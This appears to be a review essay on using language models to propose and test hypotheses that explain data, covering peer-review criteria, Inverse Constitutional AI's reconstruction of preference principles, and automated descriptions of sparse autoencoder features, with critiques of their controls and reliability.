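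Maths tutoring provides better evidence that a model can put unstated expertise into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. GPT-4o wrote the steps that experts seem to follow. It also wrote a set of steps without seeing any conversations, and earlier researchers had built a third set from interviews with expert tutors. Novices then used one of the three sets to respond to new mistakes. On a 10-point scale, the steps based on conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.57 points more than the steps written without conversations, and by 0.52 points more than the steps from interviews.

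So the conversations added something missing from both the model's prior and the experts' own account. It's less clear that this was the experts' tacit knowledge. GPT-4o scored the replies, and it rated those that followed the conversation-based steps as more caring than those that followed the interview-based steps, but not significantly more useful. When GPT-4o followed the conversation-based steps itself, its replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own, so the steps may partly describe the kind of reply GPT-4o scores highly.

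### How much 97% coverage means

Bao and colleagues argue that the hypotheses found by the search account for nearly all the variance in scores, while reviewers' stated reasons account for little of it, so the rest of what the model found can reasonably be taken as the unstated part. This depends on the 97%, which is easy to reach by chance. If each of 20 hypotheses fitted a random 16% of pairs, independently of the others, together they would cover

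1 − (1 − 0.16)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

of the pairs. After each round of five, the share left over would be 42%, 17%, 7% and 3%, so the study's stopping rule would end this meaningless search after four rounds too. The real hypotheses fitted 38% of pairs on average, well above the 16% needed.

On 5,000 new pairs, the 20 hypotheses again covered more than 95%, and the share each one fitted was similar to before (a correlation of 0.80). This shows that the checker behaves much the same way on new papers, but the random hypotheses would cover new pairs just as well.

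Coverage also leaves out how often the checker would call the *lower*-scored paper superior, whereas the validity measure in D5 subtracts the equivalent figure. A perfectly consistent checker could not prefer both papers, so a hypothesis that fits 77% of pairs would have to favour the higher-scored paper. This checker was less consistent. When the two papers changed places in the prompt, 77% of its answers stayed the same, compared with about 62% expected by chance given its rates of yes and no. It may also have formed a general impression of which paper was better and credited that paper with whatever quality the hypothesis named.

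Some of the score gaps are also due to luck. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports low agreement between pairs of reviewers at two conferences, with a correlation of 0.16 at one of them. Requiring a gap of one standard deviation removes some of this noise, but if luck still decides some pairs, hypotheses that fit nearly every pair are partly fitting luck.

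### What the data did to the proposer

The later rounds are hard to interpret because the prompt asks for hypotheses unlike the earlier ones. A model that has to produce 20 different ideas will use up its usual ones first, whether or not it has any data. The no-data runs partly control for this, since they also had four rounds and asked for distinct ideas. The hypothesis about contact with neighbouring fields came up in only 6% of those runs, so asking for variety rarely produces that hypothesis. When the team repeated the experiments with models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, a similar hypothesis was among the five with the largest gains each time, which makes a fluke unlikely.

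The control has gaps, though. An average no-data run contains about seven of the 20 data-based ideas, but two no-data runs might not share many more than that with each other, and Bao and colleagues don't report that figure. They also didn't run the no-data hypotheses through the checker, so the fourth-round ideas that a model writes without papers might fit just as many pairs.

As with ExperiGen, any change in the proposals may come from the texts rather than the human judgments. The model could have got the idea of neighbouring fields from the papers, or the idea of positioning from the "contextual background" heading in every summary. A run with swapped scores would help separate the two influences, but none of the study's 13 appendices reports one. The closest test changed the order of the papers in the prompt, but each paper kept its own score. In another check, the model's judgments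 were the same in 89% of cases when it read full papers instead of summaries, but this concerns how it checks hypotheses, not how it proposes them.

### What reviewers wrote and what they rewarded

Across the 20 hypotheses, how often reviewers mention an idea correlates at 0.49 with how often it appears in the no-data runs and at −0.14 with the share of pairs it fits. Bao and colleagues infer that reviewers state the professed standards but not the others. With only 20 hypotheses, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.06 to 0.77 for the first correlation and −0.55 to 0.32 for the second, so the second is compatible with no relationship.

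About half of the reviews also mention a paper's place in the literature, and 45% mention its presentation. Reviewers hardly ever mention neighbouring fields, background knowledge or social aspects, but this may be because they don't care about them. They also seldom mention missing implementation details, an idea the model often proposes without data.

The team also tried to predict scores from whether each review praised or criticised the 20 aspects. This explained only 6% of the variation (R² = 0.06), which they take as a sign of hidden criteria. But the reviews contain much more information about the scores than those labels captured. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model that predicted scores from the text of human reviews reached correlations of 0.68 and 0.78 in two comparisons. Some of that must come from tone, since a reviewer can sound negative without giving the real reason, so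 the correlations don't prove that the stated reasons are complete. Still, the low R² may be due more to the limits of the 20 labels than to hidden criteria.

Scores from review forms support the same conclusion. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that overall ratings at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, correlate most strongly with reviewers' scores for contribution, followed by soundness. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), overall ratings correlate most strongly with scores for impact and clarity. Reviewers score clarity separately, so it is hardly a hidden criterion. Yet in Bao and colleagues' regression, praise or criticism of the presentation made almost no difference to the score, which is another reason to doubt the labels.

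The human checks in the appendices cover only GPT-4o's labels for review comments. Three master's students labelled comments with the same instructions, and their majority vote had an overlap of 0.70 with GPT-4o's labels. If that means 70% agreement, it is barely above the 68% expected by chance from two labellers who each marked the aspects as often as GPT-4o did. A keyword count agreed better, with a correlation of 0.78. No human judged whether the hypotheses fitted the pairs, and nobody asked reviewers about them, although the same group surveyed scientists in 2026.

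The instrument also depends on the model sharing reviewers' habits, which Bao and colleagues state as an assumption. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, compared 124,615 human reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025 with reviews that one family of models wrote in early 2025. Human reviewers used to give higher scores to papers whose abstracts had many long, non-technical words, but that preference had vanished by 2025, when the coefficient had fallen from 0.142 to −0.015. The models' preference stayed at about 0.08. Unlike the models, human reviewers also rewarded variation in sentence length. These are narrow features of abstracts, but they are part of presentation, for which Bao and colleagues want the model to stand in for reviewers.

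Reviewers may still have criteria that they don't state. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* by predicting real decisions. They used HypoGeniC, ExperiGen and two other methods to find criteria that language models could put into words. They trained one model on papers' scores for those criteria and another on the papers' full text, and compared how well each ranked accepted papers above rejected ones in held-out data. The model trained on the criteria scores achieved 61% of the full-text model's improvement over guessing, one of the lowest shares among the seven fields they studied.

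Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for the remaining 39%, such as too few criteria or a weak checker, and none accounted for it. They stop short of calling it tacit knowledge. The models could not put this 39% into words even after seeing the decisions, whereas a model can easily state the unwritten code that Bao and colleagues describe.

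## Written principles that explain choices between chatbot answers

People who compare chatbot answers usually record only which one they preferred, without explaining why as peer reviewers do. AI companies use large collections of these choices to train and rank models, so it would help to know why people prefer some answers to others. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a language model writes a short list of principles that would explain the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can work even when the choices contradict the model's own preferences, so data can sometimes override a prior. Later work by an overlapping team suggests that a list's apparent success comes partly from the model that applies it.

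### From pairs of answers to a list

The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. ICAI starts with the judgments and looks for the list:

1. A model reads one pair of answers along with the person's choice, and writes several rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for other pairs, using two different prompts.
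2. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, sorts the rules into clusters.
3. The procedure keeps one random rule from each cluster, which removes most duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to the pairs. For each pair, it answers that the rule favours the first text, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. The procedure drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong answers and keeps the top few, usually five.

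To test the list, a model judge reads it together with a pair of answers and picks one. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's pick ŷ matches the person's choice y:

reconstruction accuracy = (number of pairs with ŷ = y) / (number of pairs)

Guessing scores 50%. The aim is to find the list of at most n principles with the highest accuracy.

### Preferences the model doesn't share

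Findeis and colleagues first made three small datasets, each built from three known rules with ten pairs per rule. One dataset covered matters of taste, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third favoured false, useless and rude ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote and applied the lists of principles.

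| Dataset | Accuracy with no list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary preferences | 100% | 92.2% |
| Ordinary preferences, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The team scored each list on the same 30 pairs that produced it, so these numbers don't measure how well the lists work on new cases. But the rise from 0% to 84% is a large departure from the model's prior. One list for the reversed data favours unenthusiastic responses and responses that get the US capital wrong.

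The paper gives the third rule in its dataset on taste as green over blue, yet two of the five principles in the best list favour blue, and the best run matched 29 of the 30 choices. That would be very unlikely if ten of the choices favoured green, so the paper probably states the rule backwards and the model described the data more accurately.

To test on real choices, the team used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people chose between the chatbot answers in each pair. GPT-4o wrote lists of principles from 65 pairs, and the judges applied them to 65 others. The team then repeated the test with every choice reversed.

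| Judge | Original choices, no list | Original choices, with list | Reversed choices, no list | Reversed choices, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original choices, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a list of principles than without one. In another condition, GPT-4o made up principles for each pair without seeing any human choices and scored 69%. Principles drawn from the data therefore predicted ordinary preferences no better than principles from the model's prior.

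On the reversed choices, the list raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost 40 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved with the same lists, so the result depends on a judge that can follow rules it would normally reject. Two Claude 3 models improved more, with accuracy rising from 24% and 37% to 59% and 60% when they used one of GPT-4o's best lists.

The list may have conveyed little more than "pick the worse answer", though. A judge that ignored the list and always picked the answer it would normally reject would have scored 72.3% on the reversed choices, higher than any of these results. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona", so that the model also reverses its preferences where no principle applies. Leaving near-duplicates in the list raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 70.0%, which fits that idea, since repetition adds emphasis but no new criteria.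 The results on matters of taste are better evidence that a list can carry specific information, because reversing the judge's picks there would have scored only 62%, compared with 87% for the lists.

### Why reversing the choices worked here

GPT-4o's lists fitted 66% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices, while the hypotheses Liu and colleagues obtained from flipped labels fitted only about 40% of labels flipped in the same way.

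Selection probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues took their hypotheses from a single prompt and never tested them against the flipped labels, whereas ICAI discards rules that don't fit the reversed choices. When Findeis and colleagues chose rules at random instead of testing and filtering them, accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval choices fell from 66% to 41%, about the same as with Liu and colleagues' hypotheses. On the small reversed dataset, it fell from 84% to 31%. The judge was still more accurate with these rules than with none, so the proposals had moved somewhat in the right direction, but it did worse than guessing.

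Selection can work only if the proposer offers some contrary rules. One of ICAI's two prompts ensures this by describing the selection as meant to find bad samples and asking for rules that pick out something bad. Such rules would appear whatever the data contained, which could have been a serious flaw in the test. With a single neutral prompt instead, GPT-4o still scored 65.9% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo depended more on the hint. Without it, its accuracy on the small reversed dataset fell from 84% to 63%.

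The wording of the task may matter too. ICAI's neutral prompt presents a "selected sample" and an "other sample", and the model has to explain why an annotator chose the first. An annotator might have some reason to select the worse answer. Liu and colleagues named the quality being judged, with headings such as "Funny posts", so a flipped label looked like a mistake. Neither team varied this wording on its own, so it's hard to say how much it contributed.

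A further control would have the model write candidate rules without seeing any pairs, then filter them on the reversed choices. Many rules in the reversed lists, such as preferring a response that "lacks depth in analysis", are general enough to write without data. If that procedure also reached 66%, the proposer wouldn't have needed to see the choices.

### One choice, many possible reasons

A single choice usually fits several explanations. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other says that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for context. The annotator preferred the second answer and explained the choice by tone, calling the first a little snarky and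 dismissive. A model might guess instead that the annotator chose the second answer because it is more detailed.

Bell and colleagues therefore build principles from notes like this one, and add general statements of what people want from AI. In a survey, people preferred their list to one from ICAI. That doesn't show that their list explains the choices better, since people can like a principle that had no influence on anyone's choice. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the annotator's note may also be a guess, although it comes from the person who made the choice.

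Other researchers have changed where the candidate principles come from. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses debates between model personas to bring out competing reasons for each choice. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in preference data, which a model then names.

Findeis and colleagues do not claim that annotators used the principles in their lists, and they note that quite different lists can fit the choices equally well. Their study of groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from many countries, shows how a list can predict choices and still mislead about the reasons for them. Participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than others did. A list written from 30 of their choices favoured concise answers, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those choices from 58% to 77%. But the team had used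 only pairs that Mistral-7b won, so a list that described the model's style would have scored well even if the participants liked its answers for some other reason.

ICAI can also find patterns that people wouldn't give as reasons. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles with GPT-4o mini and tested the suspicious-looking ones on about 13,000 choices. One rule favours the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly all pairs in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and matched 58% of the choices in PRISM and 57% in Chatbot Arena. Few annotators would say they reward excessive length, but researchers had already written about this bias, so the model could have produced the rule without the data.

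### Three principles in conflict

A list of principles doesn't say what to do when they disagree. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether they can freeze cooked rice. Answer A says yes and explains how to cool, store and reheat it. Answer B says, "Sure, it keeps for about a month. Enjoy!" The list has three principles, each with a record on earlier pairs:

| Principle: select the response that... | Right on earlier pairs | Vote |
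|---|---|---|
| gives practical steps | 70% | A |
| is concise | 60% | B |
| has a friendly tone | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B. If the principle with the best record decides, the winner is A. A third method weights each vote by its record. If the principles make their mistakes independently and A and B started out equally likely, the odds in favour of A are

(0.70 / 0.30) ÷ [(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.58 / 0.42)] ≈ 1.13

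so A wins narrowly. If the friendly-tone principle had been right on 62% of earlier pairs instead of 58%, B would win. All three methods follow the list.

A model judge also has to resolve the conflict, but we can't see how it does so. Suppose people prefer the more thorough answer in 70 of 100 conflicts like this one, and the judge happens to favor thorough answers. It scores 70%, while majority vote scores 30% with the same principles. Anyone who sees only the 70% will credit the list of principles, even though the judge would have scored the same without it.

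### Discovering, annotating and executing

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They divide the work into three roles. The discoverer (the proposer) writes the principles. The annotator applies each principle to each pair of answers and votes for A, B or "not applicable". The executor makes the final choice, either by counting the votes or by having a model judge read the list of principles and decide. The annotator and executor together make up the checker.

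Clifford and colleagues tested each of six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, for 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding whichever principle most improved majority-vote accuracy on the training pairs. On new pairs, the model judge averaged 64.5% accuracy and majority vote averaged 60.7%. The two methods made the same choice on 73.4% of pairs. When they disagreed, exactly one was right, and these averages imply that the judge was right about 57% of the time.

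The judge's advantage could mean that it combines the principles more sensibly, or that it adds preferences of its own. Clifford and colleagues think some of the accuracy comes from the judge's "implicit policy", and their results and setup support this. On average, a principle applied to only about 14% of training pairs, so about four of the 30 applied to a typical pair. The judge is also prompted to pick the response that is "better overall" based on the principles, which leaves room for its own preferences.

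The results on training pairs also suggest that the judge didn't rely heavily on the list of principles. Majority vote fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on new ones, because the team had chosen the principles to suit the training pairs. The judge fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. If it had relied heavily on the list, its accuracy should have fallen more, although the drop may have been smaller partly because the team had tuned the lists specifically for majority vote. The main results don't include a judge without a list, which would be the most direct comparison. In the earlier AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o did better without a list.

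Other studies have found that judges fill gaps in written criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria. The models were allowed to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every clear case right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the order of the two was swapped, that answer was ahead on more criteria, even though the instructions had ruled out majority voting.

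With reasoning turned on, three models made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing rule. When Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's much newer GPT-6.1-sol real text and no rule for trade-offs, the model did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

A judge's overall verdict can also differ from what its scores on the separate criteria would predict. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), those scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The unexplained variation may include random inconsistency as well as unstated preferences.

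### The same principle in different models

Even the votes on single principles depend on the model. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both counted it as applicable, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 50% for random votes. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its tables show that this figure is for the refined principles described below.) One model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time on repeated runs, so some of the disagreement between models is just inconsistency from run to run.

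Stronger models agreed with each other more often than weaker models did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on 65.4%. Better models may therefore interpret the same principle more similarly, although the study did not include the strongest models available in 2026.

The models also produce different principles. In an appendix, Clifford and colleagues compare the lists that DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini produced from PRISM. DeepSeek's principles include understanding the user's concern, considering relationships and fully embodying a character. GPT-4o mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving advice on cash flow and suggesting regular maintenance. When each model judged new pairs by its own list, their accuracy was almost the same, at 65.7% and 66.0%.

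A principle about cash flow must come partly from the conversations, since few people would say it describes good answers in general. But each pair of answers differs in many ways, and the principle depends on which difference the proposer names. The comparison can't show how much of the contrast is due to the models' priors. Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their accuracies matched, and the appendix has no second run by the same model to show how much a list changes by chance.

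### What refinement improves

Clifford and colleagues also tested a refined method, ICAI+, in which the discoverer tries each candidate principle on a small sample of training pairs and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a candidate is only moderately accurate, usually between 55% and 65%, the discoverer is given pairs on which the candidate succeeded and failed, and rewrites it. One resulting principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", which settles a possible conflict in advance.

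| Executor | Accuracy on new pairs, ICAI | Accuracy on new pairs, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

ICAI+ nearly closes the gap between majority vote and the model judge, and raises their agreement from 73.4% to 78.4% of pairs. This helps anyone who wants to know why a system made a choice, because a person can check a vote count. The decision tree, which tests one principle at a time, still does worse. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that minimum is 16,384, far too many for a readable tree.

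Refining the principles did little to increase agreement between models on how to interpret them. Agreement on which answer a principle favours rose from 72.2% to 73.0%, well within the margin of error, and agreement on whether it applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of that fall to GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the longer principles.

ICAI+ may also make it harder to tell whether a principle came from the data. Its average principle applies to about half of the training pairs, up from 14%, partly because the method drops candidates that rarely apply. Several of the refined principles for AlpacaEval favour accurate, complete answers and clear instructions, which a model could easily have recommended without seeing any choices. The refined principles predict choices better than the narrow ones they replaced, but the study didn't compare them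 with principles the discoverer wrote without the data.

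## Machine-written descriptions of features inside neural networks

The ICAI experiments could not separate the proposer's contribution from the data's, partly because nobody knows the real reasons behind people's choices. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem but better controls. They use a similar procedure, in which language models describe what parts of a network respond to. A proposer reads passages with numbers attached and writes a sentence to explain the numbers, and a checker tests the sentence on other passages.

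These descriptions explain activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, rather than human judgments. Anyone who has the network can compute its activations exactly for any text, and can also replace everything the network has learned with random numbers. In the main experiment of this kind, descriptions of the randomized network often scored about as well as descriptions of the trained one, even though they couldn't reveal anything learned.

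### Describing and scoring a feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The single numbers, called neurons, are hard to describe because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few patterns out of many:

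x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that pattern in x. Training pushes the sum towards x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A feature is one of these patterns, and it is active on a token when its strength there isn't zero. One feature might be active on the names of colours and on nothing else. (Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to explain human judgments, but the features in this section describe a network.)

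Machine-written descriptions began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, and then score the descriptions. OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested them and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. It also found that changing a neuron had little or none of the effect its description implied.

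Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show the proposer 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed. The proposer writes a short description.
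3. Give the checker the description and a mixture of passages, and have it predict where the feature is active.

The second step costs about $200 for a million features. The proposer receives only passages in which the feature is active, which is like having to explain people's votes on jokes from the popular jokes alone. Paulo and colleagues found that using the passages with the strongest activations leads to precise descriptions that miss the weaker cases, while using passages spread evenly over all strengths can lead to descriptions that are too broad.

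There are three common ways to score a description:

| Score | What the checker does | Measure | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether someone has marked the right tokens in a passage | AUC | 0.5 |

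AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the checker rates a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Fuzzing takes less compute than simulation and gives similar results, but Paulo and colleagues point out that a description that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can still get a high fuzzing score. They recommend using detection as well, because such descriptions tend to do worse on it.

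### Descriptions of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training, with its random starting values
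- a version with new random values that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same again, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for each token at the input
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every input token, so that the same word looked different each time

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the vector had numbers, and 32 features were active at once. The team picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was both proposer and checker. The main measure was fuzzing.

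In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The appendix shows two randomly chosen features from each layer studied. In the first five of those layers of the largest model, the average score was 0.92 for the trained version, 0.83 for the random version with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the noise control. Ten features per version are too few to measure the difference between the first two.

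A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it still treats each word consistently. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z records which of many rare things, such as particular words, are present. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same z is still present in a different mixture, so an autoencoder can recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. The noise control breaks the link between a word and its vector, so there is no z to recover.

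Heap and colleagues then measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. In random networks, entropy was low and stayed low, so most features followed one token or a few. In the trained network it rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. These are the features that suggest the network has learned something more abstract. The average score hides them, because it gives just as much credit for a feature that is active only on the word "record". One such feature in a random network scored 0.97.

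The descriptions were sometimes wrong even when they scored high. One feature in a random network was active on the word "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". The proposer described it as references to body parts or things held in the hand, and this description scored 0.92. Another feature, in the trained network, was active on "Kre" in names such as Kreber and Kreiger. The proposer wrote that it marked words starting with "Re", often suggesting repetition or return, and this description scored 0.96. In both cases, the proposer seems to have replaced a pattern of letters with a familiar meaning. The checker probably accepted "body parts" because a marked "hand" fits that description better than a marked "the" does. A more interesting feature in the trained network was active on various ways of writing Procter & Gamble, including "P&G". The proposer described it as fragments of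 words, and this description scored only 0.71.

The two kinds of control correspond to different tests on human judgments. The random network is like a group of voters who upvote every joke containing the word "bar" and no others. A proposer could describe their rule perfectly without explaining anything about humour. The noise control is closer to shuffling the votes, since the activations no longer have any regular connection to the text.

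The noise control also shows what this proposer writes when there is no pattern to find. All 19 of its published descriptions list kinds of words or punctuation, such as prepositions, articles and nouns, and only one adds that no pattern stands out. These lists fairly describe a random sample of English, and the 16 descriptions with published scores averaged 0.49. Descriptions that score above 0.9, even those for a random network, must therefore depend heavily on the passages, because a proposer can't know that a feature follows "record" and not "papers" without reading them.

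Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them. They tested one family of models with one proposer, and note that other researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks on chess games and in models with a single layer. Measures of the autoencoder's own quality can also mislead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed that autoencoders that do well on those measures may detect only a small part of the true features.

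### Scoring the same feature again

Van der Ben and colleagues asked how much a feature's score changes when the feature itself stays the same. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features per test. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the proposer (Google's Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the description. For comparison, they also tried three autoencoder designs. Gemini Flash was always the checker.

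For simulation scores on the smaller model, the paper attributes 59% of the variance to the draw of passages and less than 7% to the autoencoder's design. (An appendix table gives 50% and 2%, which leads to the same conclusion.) Someone who compares two autoencoders using one draw of passages could easily mistake luck for a better design.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

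reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores are mostly noise. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
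| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Proposer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Switching proposers changed detection scores far less than drawing new passages did, so differences between proposers can't explain most of the instability. This is some evidence that the proposer's prior isn't the only cause. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini learned from similar text and may share a prior, which would make their scores agree.

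Simulation scores for a single feature can vary widely even when its descriptions are similar. Five draws for feature 13746 in Pythia all produced descriptions of formal or technical writing, from sections of academic papers to questions on technical forums, with scores from −0.316 to 0.707. The descriptions for feature 2208 were almost word for word the same, about algebraic equations, but their scores still ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise in the scores comes from the passages used for scoring and not from changes in the description.

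The averages suggest an additional cause. Across the five draws, the mean simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If each feature had received its own random passages, averages over more than 150 features would barely have changed between draws, and the two models would not have shown the same pattern. Something in each draw must have shifted all the scores together, perhaps a random seed that picked passages from the same positions in every feature's list. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads indicates that removing this shift would raise the reliability of simulation scores only to about 0.1, so single scores would still be unreliable. But the 59% may not apply to other setups.

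The descriptions depended strongly on the source of the text. The proposer described one Apertus feature as being about headings and titles when the passages came from a general collection, physical properties when they came from web pages, attributed statements when they came from Wikipedia, and assembly language when they came from a collection of computer code. All four descriptions had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Two other published examples, one of them from Pythia, were also described as "assembly language" when the passages were code. The proposer was using the data, but it seems to have described what the passages had in common rather than what distinguished the active ones. A proposer that sees only popular jokes could make the same mistake.

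Fuzzing was unreliable no matter what changed. This is less of a problem for the comparison between trained and random networks, because Heap and colleagues compared groups of 100 features, and much of the noise in single scores cancels out in a group. The average fuzzing scores in the newer study were also only 0.51 to 0.57, so there was little signal to produce consistent results across repeated tests. Van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to keep using these scores, because no other method can handle millions of features, but to report several draws.

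### Letting a model read the activations

In activation verbalization, researchers insert a network's activations directly into a second language model, the describer, and ask it questions about them. This replaces showing a proposer the passages that activate a feature. Researchers hope the describer's answers will identify information or goals encoded in the activations, including things that aren't in the text.

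Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with a control that gave the describer the original text and the question but no activations. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and had a copy of each model describe its activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single vector into an ordinary model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the describer to answer questions about activations and then gives it the vectors for the whole text.

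| What the describer received | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| One vector (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All vectors from a layer (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Only the text | 64% | 68% |

The describer did at least as well on average without the activations. A test that a model can pass without activations can't show that it reads them, though this result doesn't prove that the describer ignored them when it had them. The team also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method did as well as LIT or better on four of the six kinds of question. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

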